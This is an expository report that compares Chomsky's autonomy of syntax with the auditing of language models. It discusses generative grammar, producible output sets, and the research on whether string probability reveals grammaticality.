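# Chomsky's separation of grammar from meaning as a model for auditing language models

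## What did Chomsky separate, and what would the same separation be in a language model?

Generative grammar is an approach to linguistics that Noam Chomsky and colleagues developed from the mid-1950s. It describes a language with a grammar, an explicit system of rules that can derive every sentence of the language and no other string of words. In the 1965 version, the grammar determines which strings are well-formed, that is, permitted by its rules, and a second system, the interpretation, assigns meanings to the results without changing them. Linguists use the term "autonomy of syntax" for the thesis that the rules of sentence form do not reduce to meaning.

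A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by choosing among them. People who audit such a model, for safety or reliability, want to know what it can write and what its writing means. Chomsky's scheme suggests establishing the range of possible outputs first, then judging them. This is an analogy, not an established audit method. How well the analogy holds depends on what Chomsky separated and on which parts of a language model could play the same roles.

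### A grammar defines a set of strings

In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), Chomsky defines a language as a finite or infinite set of sentences, each of finite length and built from a finite alphabet of symbols. We can treat the symbols as words here. Any sequence of words is a string, and the grammar has to pick out the strings that are sentences.

The simplest useful kind of grammar has four parts. It has a stock of words, a stock of category symbols such as NP for "noun phrase", a start symbol S for "sentence", and a finite list of rewrite rules. A rule X → Y permits one to replace X by Y. A derivation begins with S, applies one rule at a time, and stops when only words remain. If S ⇒* w means that some derivation leads from S to the string w, the language of a grammar G is

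L(G) = { w : S ⇒* w, and w contains only words }.

Chomsky compared a derivation to a proof. The start symbol serves as the axiom, the rewrite rules as the rules of inference, and the sentences as the theorems.

The example that made the separation famous is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Nine rules are enough to derive it (VP stands for "verb phrase", A for "adjective"):

```
S  → NP VP        A   → colorless
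NP → A NP         A   → green
NP → N            N   → ideas
VP → V Adv        V   → sleep
                  Adv → furiously
```

Each line of the derivation changes one symbol of the line above:

```
S
NP VP
A NP VP
A A NP VP
A A N VP
A A N V Adv
colorless A N V Adv
colorless green N V Adv
colorless green ideas V Adv
colorless green ideas sleep Adv
colorless green ideas sleep furiously
```

The same words in reverse order, "furiously sleep ideas green colorless", have no derivation. Every derivation starts with S → NP VP, and an NP can only become zero or more adjectives followed by "ideas", so no sentence in this language begins with "furiously". The language is infinite because the rule NP → A NP can apply to its own result. For every whole number k, there are 2^k sentences with exactly k adjectives, including "green green colorless ideas sleep furiously" for k = 3.

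No rule in Chomsky's grammar refers to what a word means. The handful of rules in his first illustration derive both "the man took the book" and "the book took the man".

In this literature, "generate" means "define". A grammar generates a string if its rules derive it, whether or not anyone ever utters it. In *On certain formal properties of grammars*, Chomsky (1959) described a grammar as a function whose range is exactly the language, and noted in a footnote that the word "generate", which he had taken from mathematical logic, was misleading people. He addressed the misunderstanding again in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), writing that a generative grammar "is not a model for a speaker or a hearer". A derivation does not describe the steps by which anybody builds a sentence. Because a language model does build its text step by step, this report uses "produce" for models and keeps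 "generate" for grammars.

### Grammatical, acceptable, meaningful, probable

By 1965 Chomsky had recast the contrast between defining sentences and uttering them as one between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the use of that knowledge in practice. A grammar describes the competence of an idealized speaker who knows the language perfectly and never forgets, tires or slips. Real speech is full of false starts and broken rules, and a linguist has to infer the competence behind it. For example, English speakers sometimes produce sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table". *The Autonomy of Syntax* (Adger 2017) recounts that psychologists have studied this error experimentally. A list of everything people produce would therefore include strings that their grammar excludes, and it would omit most of the strings that the grammar generates.

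Chomsky treated acceptability as a matter of performance. He called an utterance acceptable if it is natural and can be understood immediately, without working it out on paper. Most readers get lost in a sentence whose subject is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", a difficulty Chomsky attributed to limits of memory. The sentence is still grammatical, because it only applies the ordinary rule for relative clauses inside another relative clause. Removing a rule to exclude it would also exclude good sentences.

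A sentence can be grammatical without making sense, and vice versa. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Colorless green ideas sleeps furiously" are equally nonsensical, but only the second breaks a rule of agreement. "The child seems sleeping", another of Adger's examples, has an obvious meaning by analogy with "The book seems interesting", yet English speakers reject it.

Chomsky also separated grammar from probability. The statistical models he considered in 1956 choose each word according to how often it followed the previous n words in a sample of English. The larger n is, the more the output resembles English. But it was fair to assume that no two neighboring words of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" had ever occurred together, in that order or reversed, so such a model had no basis for preferring either the sentence or its reversal. Speakers do distinguish them, reading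 the first with normal sentence intonation and the second like a list, with a falling tone on every word. Chomsky argued that if one ranked all strings of a given length by their statistical closeness to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the ranking. Later statistical models do distinguish these two strings, but that does not settle whether probability can ever show that a string is grammatical.

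Chomsky had a second objection, which does not depend on statistics. A device that writes from left to right and has a fixed number of internal states cannot define the language that consists of ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, because it would have to store how many a's it had written, and that number has no limit. Two rewrite rules, Z → ab and Z → aZb, define this language. English has the same pattern, because "if" requires a later "then", "either" requires a later "or", and one such pair can sit inside another to any depth. The argument concerns the language that a grammar defines, and human speakers cannot produce all of that language either, because their memory is finite.

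### Meaning attaches to structures

*Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* divides a grammar into three components. The syntactic component generates structures, the phonological component turns them into sound, and the semantic component gives them meanings. Chomsky called the last two "purely interpretive", meaning that they work on what the syntax supplies and add no sentences themselves. The syntax supplies each sentence with a surface structure, which determines its pronunciation, and a deep structure, which determines its meaning.

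The verbs "expect" and "persuade" show why Chomsky wanted two levels of structure. "I expected a specialist to examine John" and "I expected John to be examined by a specialist" are true in the same circumstances. If "persuaded" replaces "expected", they no longer are, because the speaker persuades the specialist in the first sentence and John in the second. The two verbs appear in the same surface pattern, but in the deep structure "persuade" has both a person and an embedded sentence as objects, while "expect" has only the embedded sentence.

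The interpretation thus works on structures, and a bare string is not enough for it. The 1956 paper has a compact example in "they are flying planes". Chomsky's rules allow "are flying" as a verb and "flying planes" as a noun phrase, so the grammar derives the string in two ways:

```
they – are flying – planes     (those pilots are flying planes)
they – are – flying planes     (those specks in the sky are planes)
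```

If I is the interpretation and t₁ and t₂ are the two structures, then I(t₁) is a statement about pilots and I(t₂) is a statement about specks. No function given only the four words could return the right statement. Programming languages avoid this problem because their designers choose rules that give every valid string a single structure.

Readers rarely notice that they are choosing a structure for a sentence. Chomsky observed that a listener who hears the similar sentence "flying planes can be dangerous" in a suitable context immediately takes it one way and misses the ambiguity. The listener may reject the other reading as forced when someone points it out. An auditor reading a model's transcripts is in the same position, because the transcripts record only strings of words and the auditor supplies their structure.

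### The dispute within linguistics

Chomsky's own account of "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" changed. In 1956 he treated it simply as grammatical, but in 1965 he listed it among deviant sentences, beside "golf plays John". In between, he had added selectional rules, which restrict which nouns go with which verbs and which the nine-rule grammar lacks. "Frighten" requires an animate object, so "sincerity may frighten the boy" is well-formed and "the boy may frighten sincerity" is not. Other rules fix the kind of phrase that a verb takes, and breaking those is worse, as in "John elapsed that Bill will come". Chomsky now treated grammaticality as a matter of degree and ranked three failures from most to least severe. "Sincerity may virtue the boy" puts a noun where a verb should be, "sincerity may elapse the boy" gives an object to a verb that takes none, and "sincerity may admire the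 boy" only has the wrong sort of subject.

Chomsky left open whether selectional rules belong to syntax. If they were moved to the semantic component, the grammar would again generate the sentence about green ideas as well-formed. One argument for this is that "It is nonsense to speak of frightening sincerity" is a faultless sentence, even though "frightening sincerity" breaks a selectional rule. But the move would still leave some rules in the syntax that seem to involve meaning. "The book who you read was a best seller" is bad English because "who" requires a human being, yet nobody misunderstands it. Chomsky called his own arrangement a "conservative compromise", and when he wrote of the boundary between syntax and semantics he added "(if there is one)".

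Other linguists concluded that there was no boundary between syntax and semantics. George Lakoff made the first suggestions in 1963, and by 1967 he, Paul Postal, Robin Lakoff, John Robert Ross and James McCawley had worked out what became generative semantics. According to *The origin and development of generative semantics*, removing this boundary was the cornerstone of the movement. Its members broke words down into smaller elements of meaning, borrowed notions from logic, and rejected deep structure. Without deep structure, the 1965 scheme has no purely syntactic object to interpret.

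Ronald Langacker's Cognitive Grammar and Adele Goldberg's construction grammar reject the separation. On their view, as Adger explains it, speakers learn patterns that pair a form with a meaning by generalizing from the expressions they hear. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" fits the patterns of English, although its meanings clash. Changing "sleep" to "sleeps" produces a string that fits no pattern. The theory can therefore correctly classify the first as grammatical and the second as ungrammatical without an independent syntax.

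Adger still defends autonomy, though in a weaker form than its reputation suggests. He argues that grammar can't be reduced to meaning or probability, even though it is connected to both. Part of his evidence is an experiment he ran with Jennifer Culbertson. English speakers learned an artificial language in which the noun comes first, and during training they saw only one modifier at a time. They then translated phrases with two modifiers. If they had stored their knowledge of English as likely word-to-word transitions, they should have kept the English order of the modifiers and said "boxes three big". They overwhelmingly preferred "boxes big three", which reverses that order but, as in English, keeps the adjective closer to the noun than the numeral is.

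Adger's other main argument concerns pronouns. In "No woman denies that she has written a novel", "she" can stand for each woman in turn, but in "A man who no woman likes denies that she has written a novel", it cannot. Adger explains this by sentence structure. In the second sentence, "no woman" is inside a relative clause, so a pronoun outside that clause can't depend on it. Karen van Hoek had proposed an explanation from meaning, in which the phrase a pronoun depends on must be the more prominent thing in the scene, the figure against a background. The verb "contain" is a problem for her theory because its object is the figure and its subject is the background. Yet the pronoun can depend on the subject, as in "Each book contains its author's biography as an initial chapter", and not on the object, as in "Its initial chapter contains a synopsis of each book". This is good evidence against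 van Hoek's theory, but weaker evidence that no meaning-based theory could succeed.

Adger also concedes that the categories syntax arranges may take their content from general thought. For instance, English may use the order "three green balls" because picking out the green balls first and then taking three is less work than forming every possible group of three and checking the colors. But he insists that there is a system that builds structures by its own rules.

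The most recent challenge comes from Edward Gibson, a cognitive scientist at MIT. His book *Syntax* (Gibson, 2025) represents a sentence as a set of links between words, called dependencies. In the green-ideas sentence, both adjectives depend on "ideas", and "ideas" and "furiously" depend on "sleep". In the summary of a talk scheduled by the Linguistic Society of America for November 2026, Gibson describes a language's syntax as simply its set of dependency rules, and argues that the way words rely on one another for meaning determines the dependencies. He notes that readers find long dependencies harder to process and that languages tend to order words to keep them short, though legal prose is an exception. He also argues that the success of large language models challenges the claim that syntax is too complex to learn from examples alone. He speculates that models learn a dependency grammar,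 much as children do.

An audit can proceed without settling this disagreement. Gibson's dependencies and the nine rewrite rules can permit the same strings, and the disagreement is about why those strings are permitted. An auditor needs a range of strings that can be specified before anyone judges their meaning. But the line between form and meaning has moved as the theory has changed, even within Chomsky's own work, so anyone who relies on such a line has to say where they draw it.

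### How a language model assigns probability

A language model works on tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks and other short pieces of text. A program called a tokenizer might split "colorless" into "color" and "less" and look up each piece in a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If z_t is the score of token t, the standard conversion, the softmax function, is

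p(t | text so far) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

To produce text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special marker that ends the response. The probability of a complete response y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁),

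where yₙ is the end marker. This is the string probability of the response.

The procedure descends from the devices that Chomsky dismissed in 1956, which also wrote from left to right and chose each word by its probability after the preceding ones. His objections do not necessarily apply to modern models, and Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call the assumption that they do the "String Statistics Strawman". The old devices kept a table of counts for short sequences, while a modern model computes its probabilities with a large neural network that can take thousands of preceding words into account. A system that learns from strings may also come to represent more than strings, just as people learn language from sound but end up knowing more than sound. In 2017, Adger could still point to neural networks that lost track of a verb's subject when other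 nouns intervened. Futrell and Mahowald cite tests and interventions on the internal states of newer models which indicate that these represent hierarchical structure, though they grant that the structure is sometimes wrong and does not always generalize as a person's would.

A grammar can have both rules and probabilities. In the nine-rule grammar, for example, an NP could take an adjective with probability 0.4 and become a plain noun with probability 0.6, with the two adjectives equally likely. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would then have probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.024, and the reversed string would have probability exactly zero. The rules are separate from the numbers, so removing the numbers would leave the set of well-formed strings unchanged.

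Training gives a language model a single distribution in which many causes affect each probability, so there is nothing comparable to erase. "The book took the man" may be unlikely because books do not take people. "The gentleman purloined the volume" may be unlikely because few people write that way, and "the man book the took" may be unlikely because it is not English. The topic of the conversation also affects all three probabilities. One cannot tell from the probability alone which cause was at work.

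Developers shape the distribution in stages. They first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, they train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to raise the probability of responses that people, other models or automatic checks have scored highly. Post-training usually adjusts the same network. It moves probability from some responses to others. If a model has learned to refuse a dangerous request, the refusal is very likely and the dangerous answer very unlikely, perhaps one in a billion, but the answer is still in the set of strings to which the model gives some probability.

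### What a model can produce

Ignoring rounding error, a standard language model gives every finite string of tokens a nonzero probability, including "furiously sleep ideas green colorless". The exponential function is positive for every score, so softmax gives every token a probability above zero, and the product of these probabilities is also above zero. If "can produce" meant "has a nonzero probability of producing", every model could produce every string, and there would be nothing to audit.

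A usable definition needs a threshold. Fix a model, a prompt x and the sampling settings s, and choose a small number ε. A string y is producible at threshold ε if its probability as a complete response exceeds ε:

Prod(x, s, ε) = { y : P_s(y | x) > ε }.

The choice of ε depends on how much the model will be used. A response with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear in a thousand test runs, but it will almost certainly appear in ten million runs on the same prompt.

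The definition of a producible string has to include the prompt, because the prompt can completely change whether a model is likely to produce that string. A model is very unlikely to write the green-ideas sentence backwards unprompted, but a capable model will very probably repeat the reversed string word for word if asked. If we counted every string that a model could produce under any prompt, a model that is good at copying would again be able to produce almost any short text.

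Sampling settings matter for a similar reason. The most common is temperature, a number τ that the software divides all scores by before applying softmax. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at τ = 1. At τ = 2 they have 0.75 and 0.25, and at τ = 0.5 about 0.99 and 0.01. Other settings discard unlikely tokens at every step and redistribute their probability among the rest, which gives some strings a probability of zero. If the software always takes the most likely token, a prompt has only one possible response. The producible set differs in each of these cases, even though the model's weights are the same.

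A producible set is always finite, whereas the language of a grammar is usually infinite. The set has fewer than 1/ε members because the probabilities of all responses cannot add up to more than 1. Long responses also drop out of the set. If a response has 200 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, even though each token was the most likely one. A model asked for an essay will write one, but quite possibly no single essay is producible at any threshold an auditor would consider.

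### From grammar to audit

An oracle here is a fixed, computable test that takes a complete response and returns pass or fail, such as a program that runs a piece of code against test cases. A stated meaning is a model's own written account of its output, reasons or knowledge.

| Chomsky's scheme | Audit of a language model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A grammar generates well-formed structures | The producible set, for a fixed prompt, settings and ε | Finite, and a fact about behavior; no list of rules comes with it |
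| An interpretation assigns a meaning to each structure | An oracle or a human reader judges each response | Both start from strings; an oracle returns only pass or fail |
| No counterpart | Stated meaning | It is itself text that the model produced |

The first row replaces competence with performance. A grammar describes what an ideal speaker knows, not what actual speakers do. The producible set contains what a particular system is likely to produce under particular conditions, including its mistakes. That may be more useful to an auditor, because a harmful response does harm whether or not it reflects knowledge. But a grammar is more convenient, mainly because its rules can be used in proofs. For example, anyone can use the nine rules to prove that no sentence begins with "furiously". A producible set comes with no such rules, so an auditor has to learn about it by computing probabilities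 or by sampling.

In the second row the order of work comes under strain. Chomsky's interpretation waits for the grammar to finish. With long responses an auditor cannot proceed that way, because the probability of a kind of content is spread over a vast number of wordings, each of which falls below any reasonable ε. A million wordings of the same dangerous instructions, each with a probability of one in ten million, add up to one chance in ten. To add them up, one must first recognize that they belong together, and that is a judgment about meaning. With an oracle O, the quantity of interest is

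P(O passes | x) = Σ P_s(y | x), summed over all y that O passes,

and the test for meaning stands inside the definition of what the auditor wants to measure. Form and meaning remain distinct, in that O does not depend on the model and the model's probabilities do not depend on O. They no longer come one after the other.

The third row has no counterpart because Chomsky deliberately left the speaker's account out of the grammar. He wrote in 1965 that a grammar specifies what speakers know, not what they may report about it, and that their reports can be wrong. Few English speakers realize that "I had a book stolen" has at least three structures: someone stole the speaker's book, the speaker hired a thief, or the speaker nearly got away with a theft. Chomsky admitted that his earlier sketches of English grammar had missed the difference between "persuade" and "expect". He still counted speakers'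 reports as evidence, sometimes compelling evidence, to consider along with everything else known about the language.

A language model's report on its own language is harder to set aside, because models explain themselves fluently and users ask them to. Futrell and Mahowald raise the possibility that a model uses an entirely different system to answer explicit questions about language than to write ordinary text. If so, an auditor would learn little from even a correct explanation about how the model produced the text. The explanation is also another response, drawn from the same kind of distribution as the text it explains. It has its own string probability, it changes with the prompt and the temperature, and someone still has to interpret it.

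## Can a string's probability show whether it is grammatical?

In 1957 Chomsky repeated his claim that a statistical ranking of strings would have grammatical and ungrammatical ones mixed throughout, and concluded that probability has no direct bearing on which strings are grammatical. If he was right, an auditor who can compute the probability a language model gives to every string still can't tell from those probabilities which strings are grammatical. Later measurements found the same mixing, even in the rankings of large neural models. But they also indicate that probability carries some information about grammar, which an auditor can extract by comparing strings that differ only by a single error.

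### The assumption about unseen words

One of Chomsky's examples was the unfinished sentence "I saw a fragile ...". A speaker may never have heard "whale" or "of" in that position, yet knows at once that only "whale" fits. Chomsky thought a statistical model could not distinguish the two, since both had a frequency of zero. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, replied that Chomsky had assumed, without stating it, that a model must give zero probability to whatever it has not seen. Only a model that copies the relative frequencies in its training text does this. A method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, published in 1953, already set aside some probability for unseen events.

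Setting probability aside does not by itself favor "whale" over "of". Pereira's own model also groups words. It has no separate entry for each pair of neighboring words, and instead goes from one word to the next through 16 hidden classes:

p(next word | current word) = Σ_c p(next word | c) × p(c | current word),

where c runs over the classes. Nobody labels the classes; the training procedure picks whatever grouping predicts the text best. If "fragile" and "large" tend to precede the same sorts of words, they get similar class probabilities, and the model can then expect a noun after "fragile" even if it has never seen that noun there. The model is also small. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it needs about 320,000 numbers, against 100 million for a full table of pairs.

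Pereira trained this model on newspaper text. It gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times the probability of the same words in reverse order.

That answers Chomsky's example but not his wider claim. The two strings contain the same five words, so length and rare vocabulary could not favor either one, but both would affect a ranking of all strings. Chomsky also objected that probabilities mix in knowledge of the world, as Manning (2003) summarizes it in *Probabilistic Syntax*. For example, "New York" occurs more often in text than "Dayton, Ohio", for no linguistic reason. A model that predicts text well has to reproduce that difference, however it handles unseen words.

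### Messages and errors

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, made this mixture explicit. They treat a string as the outcome of two hidden things: the message, which is the content that a speaker intends to express, and whether the speaker expresses it according to the rules. Let m be the message, and let g be 1 if the speaker follows the rules and 0 if there is an error. The probability of a string s is then

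P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m),

summed over all messages and both values of g. P(m) says how often people want to express the message, P(g | m) how often they get it right or wrong, and P(s | m, g) how likely they are to end up with this particular string. The equation describes where text comes from. A model that has learned to predict the text should have string probabilities close to P(s), whatever goes on inside it.

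For simplicity, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one error-free string. They therefore count the choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express different messages. An ambiguous string like "they are flying planes" has a single message that covers both of its meanings. A string is grammatical if it is the error-free string for some message. Hu and colleagues thus take the grammar as given and work out how it should affect the probabilities of strings.

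Errors usually leave a string close to the correct one. Suppose that each further error has a small probability r, and that there are K different errors one could make at each step. The contribution of message m to a string that is d errors away from its correct expression is then roughly

(1 − r) × (r/K)^d × P(m).

For example, if r = 1/100 and K = 10, each error divides the probability by 1,000. But one message can easily be more than 1,000 times as common as another.

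Hu and colleagues illustrate this with eight strings, formed by choosing "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges":

```
grammatical:     The moon emerges    A moon emerges    The moons emerge

ungrammatical:   The moon emerge     The moons emerges
                 A moon emerge       A moons emerge    A moons emerges
```

People write about one moon far more often than about several. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gives the three grammatical strings higher log probabilities on average. But it gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". This need not mean that GPT-2 has failed to learn subject-verb agreement, since the common message may raise the string's probability more than the error lowers it.

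The remedy is to compare minimal pairs, which are two strings with nearly the same message, one of which contains a single grammatical error, such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge". "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself" are not a minimal pair because their messages differ. Sentences about an unnamed "he" are far more common than sentences about someone called Cordelia, so a model could reasonably give the second string the higher probability even though it is ungrammatical.

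Two strings that differ by one word may still not make a fair comparison. Hu and colleagues count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" as a minimal pair because one error separates them. But their definition also requires that the ungrammatical string most likely be a failed attempt at the grammatical one, and "The moon emerge" looks more like a failed attempt at "The moon emerges". Anyone who builds such a test therefore has to judge which sentence was intended.

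For a good minimal pair, the equation simplifies. The grammatical string has a probability of about P(m) and the ungrammatical one about (r/K) × P(m), so their ratio depends only on the error. This holds if errors are rare and about equally common for all messages. Hu and colleagues mention a likely exception in sentences with three clauses nested inside one another, where errors are probably more common. The simplification also fails for a grammatical string that people mostly write by accident. "The untied nations" is well-formed, but most of its probability presumably comes from people who meant "united".

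### Tests on pairs

Hu and colleagues tested the equation's three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. For English they used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Llama-3-70B, with 70 billion. For Chinese they used a similar small model and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. All four were base models, which had no post-training.

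Most of the pairs came from existing benchmarks. The best known is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has about 67,000 template-generated English pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

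Hu and colleagues first predicted that the two probabilities in a pair would rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. They found a strong correlation in both languages, which generally weakened as the messages in a pair became less similar. They estimated similarity by having another model represent each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The correlation is weak evidence for the theory, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would have correlated probabilities under almost any theory.

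The second prediction, which was harder to satisfy, was that larger drops in probability within a pair should accompany larger drops in people's ratings. If ratings, like log-probabilities, reflect both a sentence's message and its errors, subtracting one rating from the other should cancel out the message. Hu and colleagues took English sentences from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and Chinese ones from a syntax textbook. Native speakers had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. The researchers excluded the least similar pairs, such as one that paired a sentence about bruised apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Among the remaining pairs, the drops in probability correlated with the drops in ratings in both languages.

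This agreement should also have weakened as the messages diverged. It did in English, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs may have varied less in similarity, that the tool for comparing meanings may have been worse in Chinese, or that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different things. The Chinese set also had only 213 pairs before the exclusions. The data from both languages therefore support the basic link between probability and human judgment, but the evidence that messages affect it comes only from English.

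Even in a genuine minimal pair, the two sentences may differ only slightly in probability. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) compares "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" with "The key to the cabinets are rusty". GPT-2 gives the first only about 3.25 times the probability of the second. People often use a plural verb with a singular subject when a plural noun comes just before the verb, so a model trained on their text should not assign this error a very low probability.

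### Strings without partners

The third prediction concerns Chomsky's ranking. Take a grammatical string and an unrelated ungrammatical one, with messages m₁ and m₂, and suppose that the second contains one error. Then

log P(grammatical) − log P(ungrammatical) ≈ [log P(m₁) − log P(m₂)] + log(K/r).

The last term always favors the grammatical string, but the bracket can be much larger and can favor either string. Suppose again that an error lowers a string's probability by a factor of 1,000, or three powers of ten, and that message probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of four powers of ten. A random grammatical string would then be more probable than a random ungrammatical one only about 70% of the time, even though every ungrammatical string would be less probable than its own corrected version. With a standard deviation of one power of ten,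 the figure would be 98%.

Researchers call this figure the area under the curve, or AUC. A value of 1 means every grammatical string scores higher than every ungrammatical one, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance. Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from five English datasets and found that the AUC never exceeded 0.75 for either GPT-2 or Llama-3-70B. The same models picked the right sentence in about 80% of minimal pairs.

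They also tried to remove influences on probability that have nothing to do with grammar. One is length, because long sentences tend to have lower probabilities than short ones. A simple correction is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, N.

Another is word frequency. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein proposed in 2012, corrects for both:

SLOR(s) = (1/N) × [log P(s) − Σ log p(wₙ)],

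where p(wₙ) is how often the token wₙ occurs in text overall. Suppose that a rare name makes up one in a million tokens, and the model gives it a probability of one in 100,000 in this sentence. Suppose that "the" makes up one token in twenty and the model gives it a probability of one half. Both are ten times as likely here as elsewhere, so both add the same amount to the score. Hu and colleagues showed that SLOR measures, on average, how strongly each token is associated with the ones before it.

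SLOR and the simple length correction worked better than the raw probability, but the 0.75 ceiling includes their results. Neither can correct for plausibility. "The man took the book" and "the book took the man" have the same words and length, so each correction adjusts them identically and does not remove the difference in probability between them.

Newer models give similar results. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used the length-corrected probability to test six base models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They also tested the four Llama and Gemma models on other languages.

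| Test set | AUC, all sentences pooled | Accuracy within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (English) | 0.58–0.62 | 75–80% |
| CoLA (English) | 0.62–0.70 | no pairs |
| SyntaxGym (English) | 0.49–0.56 | not measured |
| BLiMP-NL (Dutch) | 0.58–0.63 | 75–86% |
| SLING (Chinese) | 0.55–0.58 | 59–65% |
| RuCoLA (Russian) | 0.44–0.47 | no pairs |

The Russian scores are below 0.5, so the ungrammatical sentences tended to have higher probabilities. Hu and colleagues had noted that this could happen if the ungrammatical sentences in a collection express more common messages.

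Another part of their theory fits the evidence less well. They expected better models to separate grammatical and ungrammatical sentences more clearly, because such models should give errors less probability and plausible messages more. But Wang and colleagues found that Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters performed about the same on BLiMP, both with an AUC of about 0.61 and an accuracy of 78 or 79%. Two models are too few to refute the expectation, but these results give no reason to think that larger models will remove the overlap.

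The averages also hide large differences between rules. On the BLiMP pairs that test whether a word like "themselves" matches its subject, Wang and colleagues' six models were right 98 or 99% of the time. On pairs that test restrictions on forming questions, such as the one that rules out "What did Ann buy bread and?", they were right only 64 to 72% of the time. An auditor who wants to know whether a model follows a particular rule needs the score for that rule.

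Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested more models, 25 in all, ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters and including some from the Qwen3 family. All of them did better than chance on BLiMP pairs. The main question in both 2026 papers is whether a model's internal activations separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Wang and colleagues left out models trained to follow instructions, because that training changes the probabilities in task-specific ways. The figures above may therefore not apply to the models most people use.

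### Why no threshold can work

In a language with infinitely many sentences, no probability threshold can separate the grammatical strings from the ungrammatical ones. For any threshold t above zero, no more than 1/t strings can reach it, as with a producible set, so infinitely many grammatical strings fall below it. Lowering the threshold to zero includes them but also lets in every ungrammatical string, because a standard language model gives all strings a probability above zero.

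Suppose a model gives the reverse of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" a probability of 10⁻³⁰. At most 10³⁰ strings can have a probability that high. But the nine-rule grammar for the original sentence generates 2¹⁰⁰ sentences with exactly 100 adjectives, which is about 1.27 × 10³⁰, so some of these must be less probable than the reversed sentence, however good the model is. Hu and colleagues make the more general point that any ungrammatical string with a positive probability is more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones.

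The proof applies to raw probability and relies on sentences of unlimited length. It does not rule out a threshold on a length-corrected score, or one for strings of a fixed length, which is the case Chomsky discussed. In that case, the evidence against a threshold is the measured overlap between grammatical and ungrammatical strings. An auditor therefore can't also use the ε in the definition of a producible set as a test of grammaticality, because there are grammatical and ungrammatical strings on both sides of it.

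### Objections to using probability at all

The linguist Roni Katzir argues that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. In 2023 he gave ChatGPT the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. ChatGPT chose "are", which does not agree with "duck", over "destroys", which is grammatical but an unexpected thing for a duck to do.

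Hu and colleagues' framework suggests that choosing between "are" and "destroys" mixes grammar with plausibility, because the two words lead to different messages. Comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" would be a fairer test. Katzir's example also relies on asking the model for a verdict, which requires more than a command of grammar. He is right that a string probability has no separate part for grammaticality, and Hu and colleagues' equation implies the same. They disagree with him about whether a careful comparison of probabilities can recover grammaticality.

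Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object to comparing sentences in minimal pairs, which Hu and others had done to argue that models match human judgments. People can judge a single sentence without seeing a corrected version, so Leivada and colleagues argue that a model that needs the pair is doing something different, and that testing it this way holds it to a lower standard. They also argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad. They found that the best possible threshold classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one version of GPT-3 and 58% for another. For 13 open models, the best thresholds were right 55 to 61% of the time.

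Hu and colleagues accept these results but not the inference, because their theory predicts a large overlap even for a model that has learned the grammar. They add that a fair test must suit its subject, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. A language model is trained to predict text, which does not require a cutoff between good and bad sentences.

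This reply defeats the threshold argument, but it also means that the pooled results can't support either side, because a model that had learned no grammar would also show a large overlap. The case for grammatical knowledge has to come from the pairs, and Leivada and colleagues suggest that models may assign higher probability to the grammatical sentences in those pairs simply because such sentences are more common in their training data. Repetition of whole sentences probably doesn't explain the results, because models do well on sentences that benchmark designers assembled from templates. Familiarity with smaller patterns is harder to rule out. But for linguists who hold that a grammar consists of patterns learned from use, familiarity that extends to new sentences would itself be a kind of grammatical knowledge.

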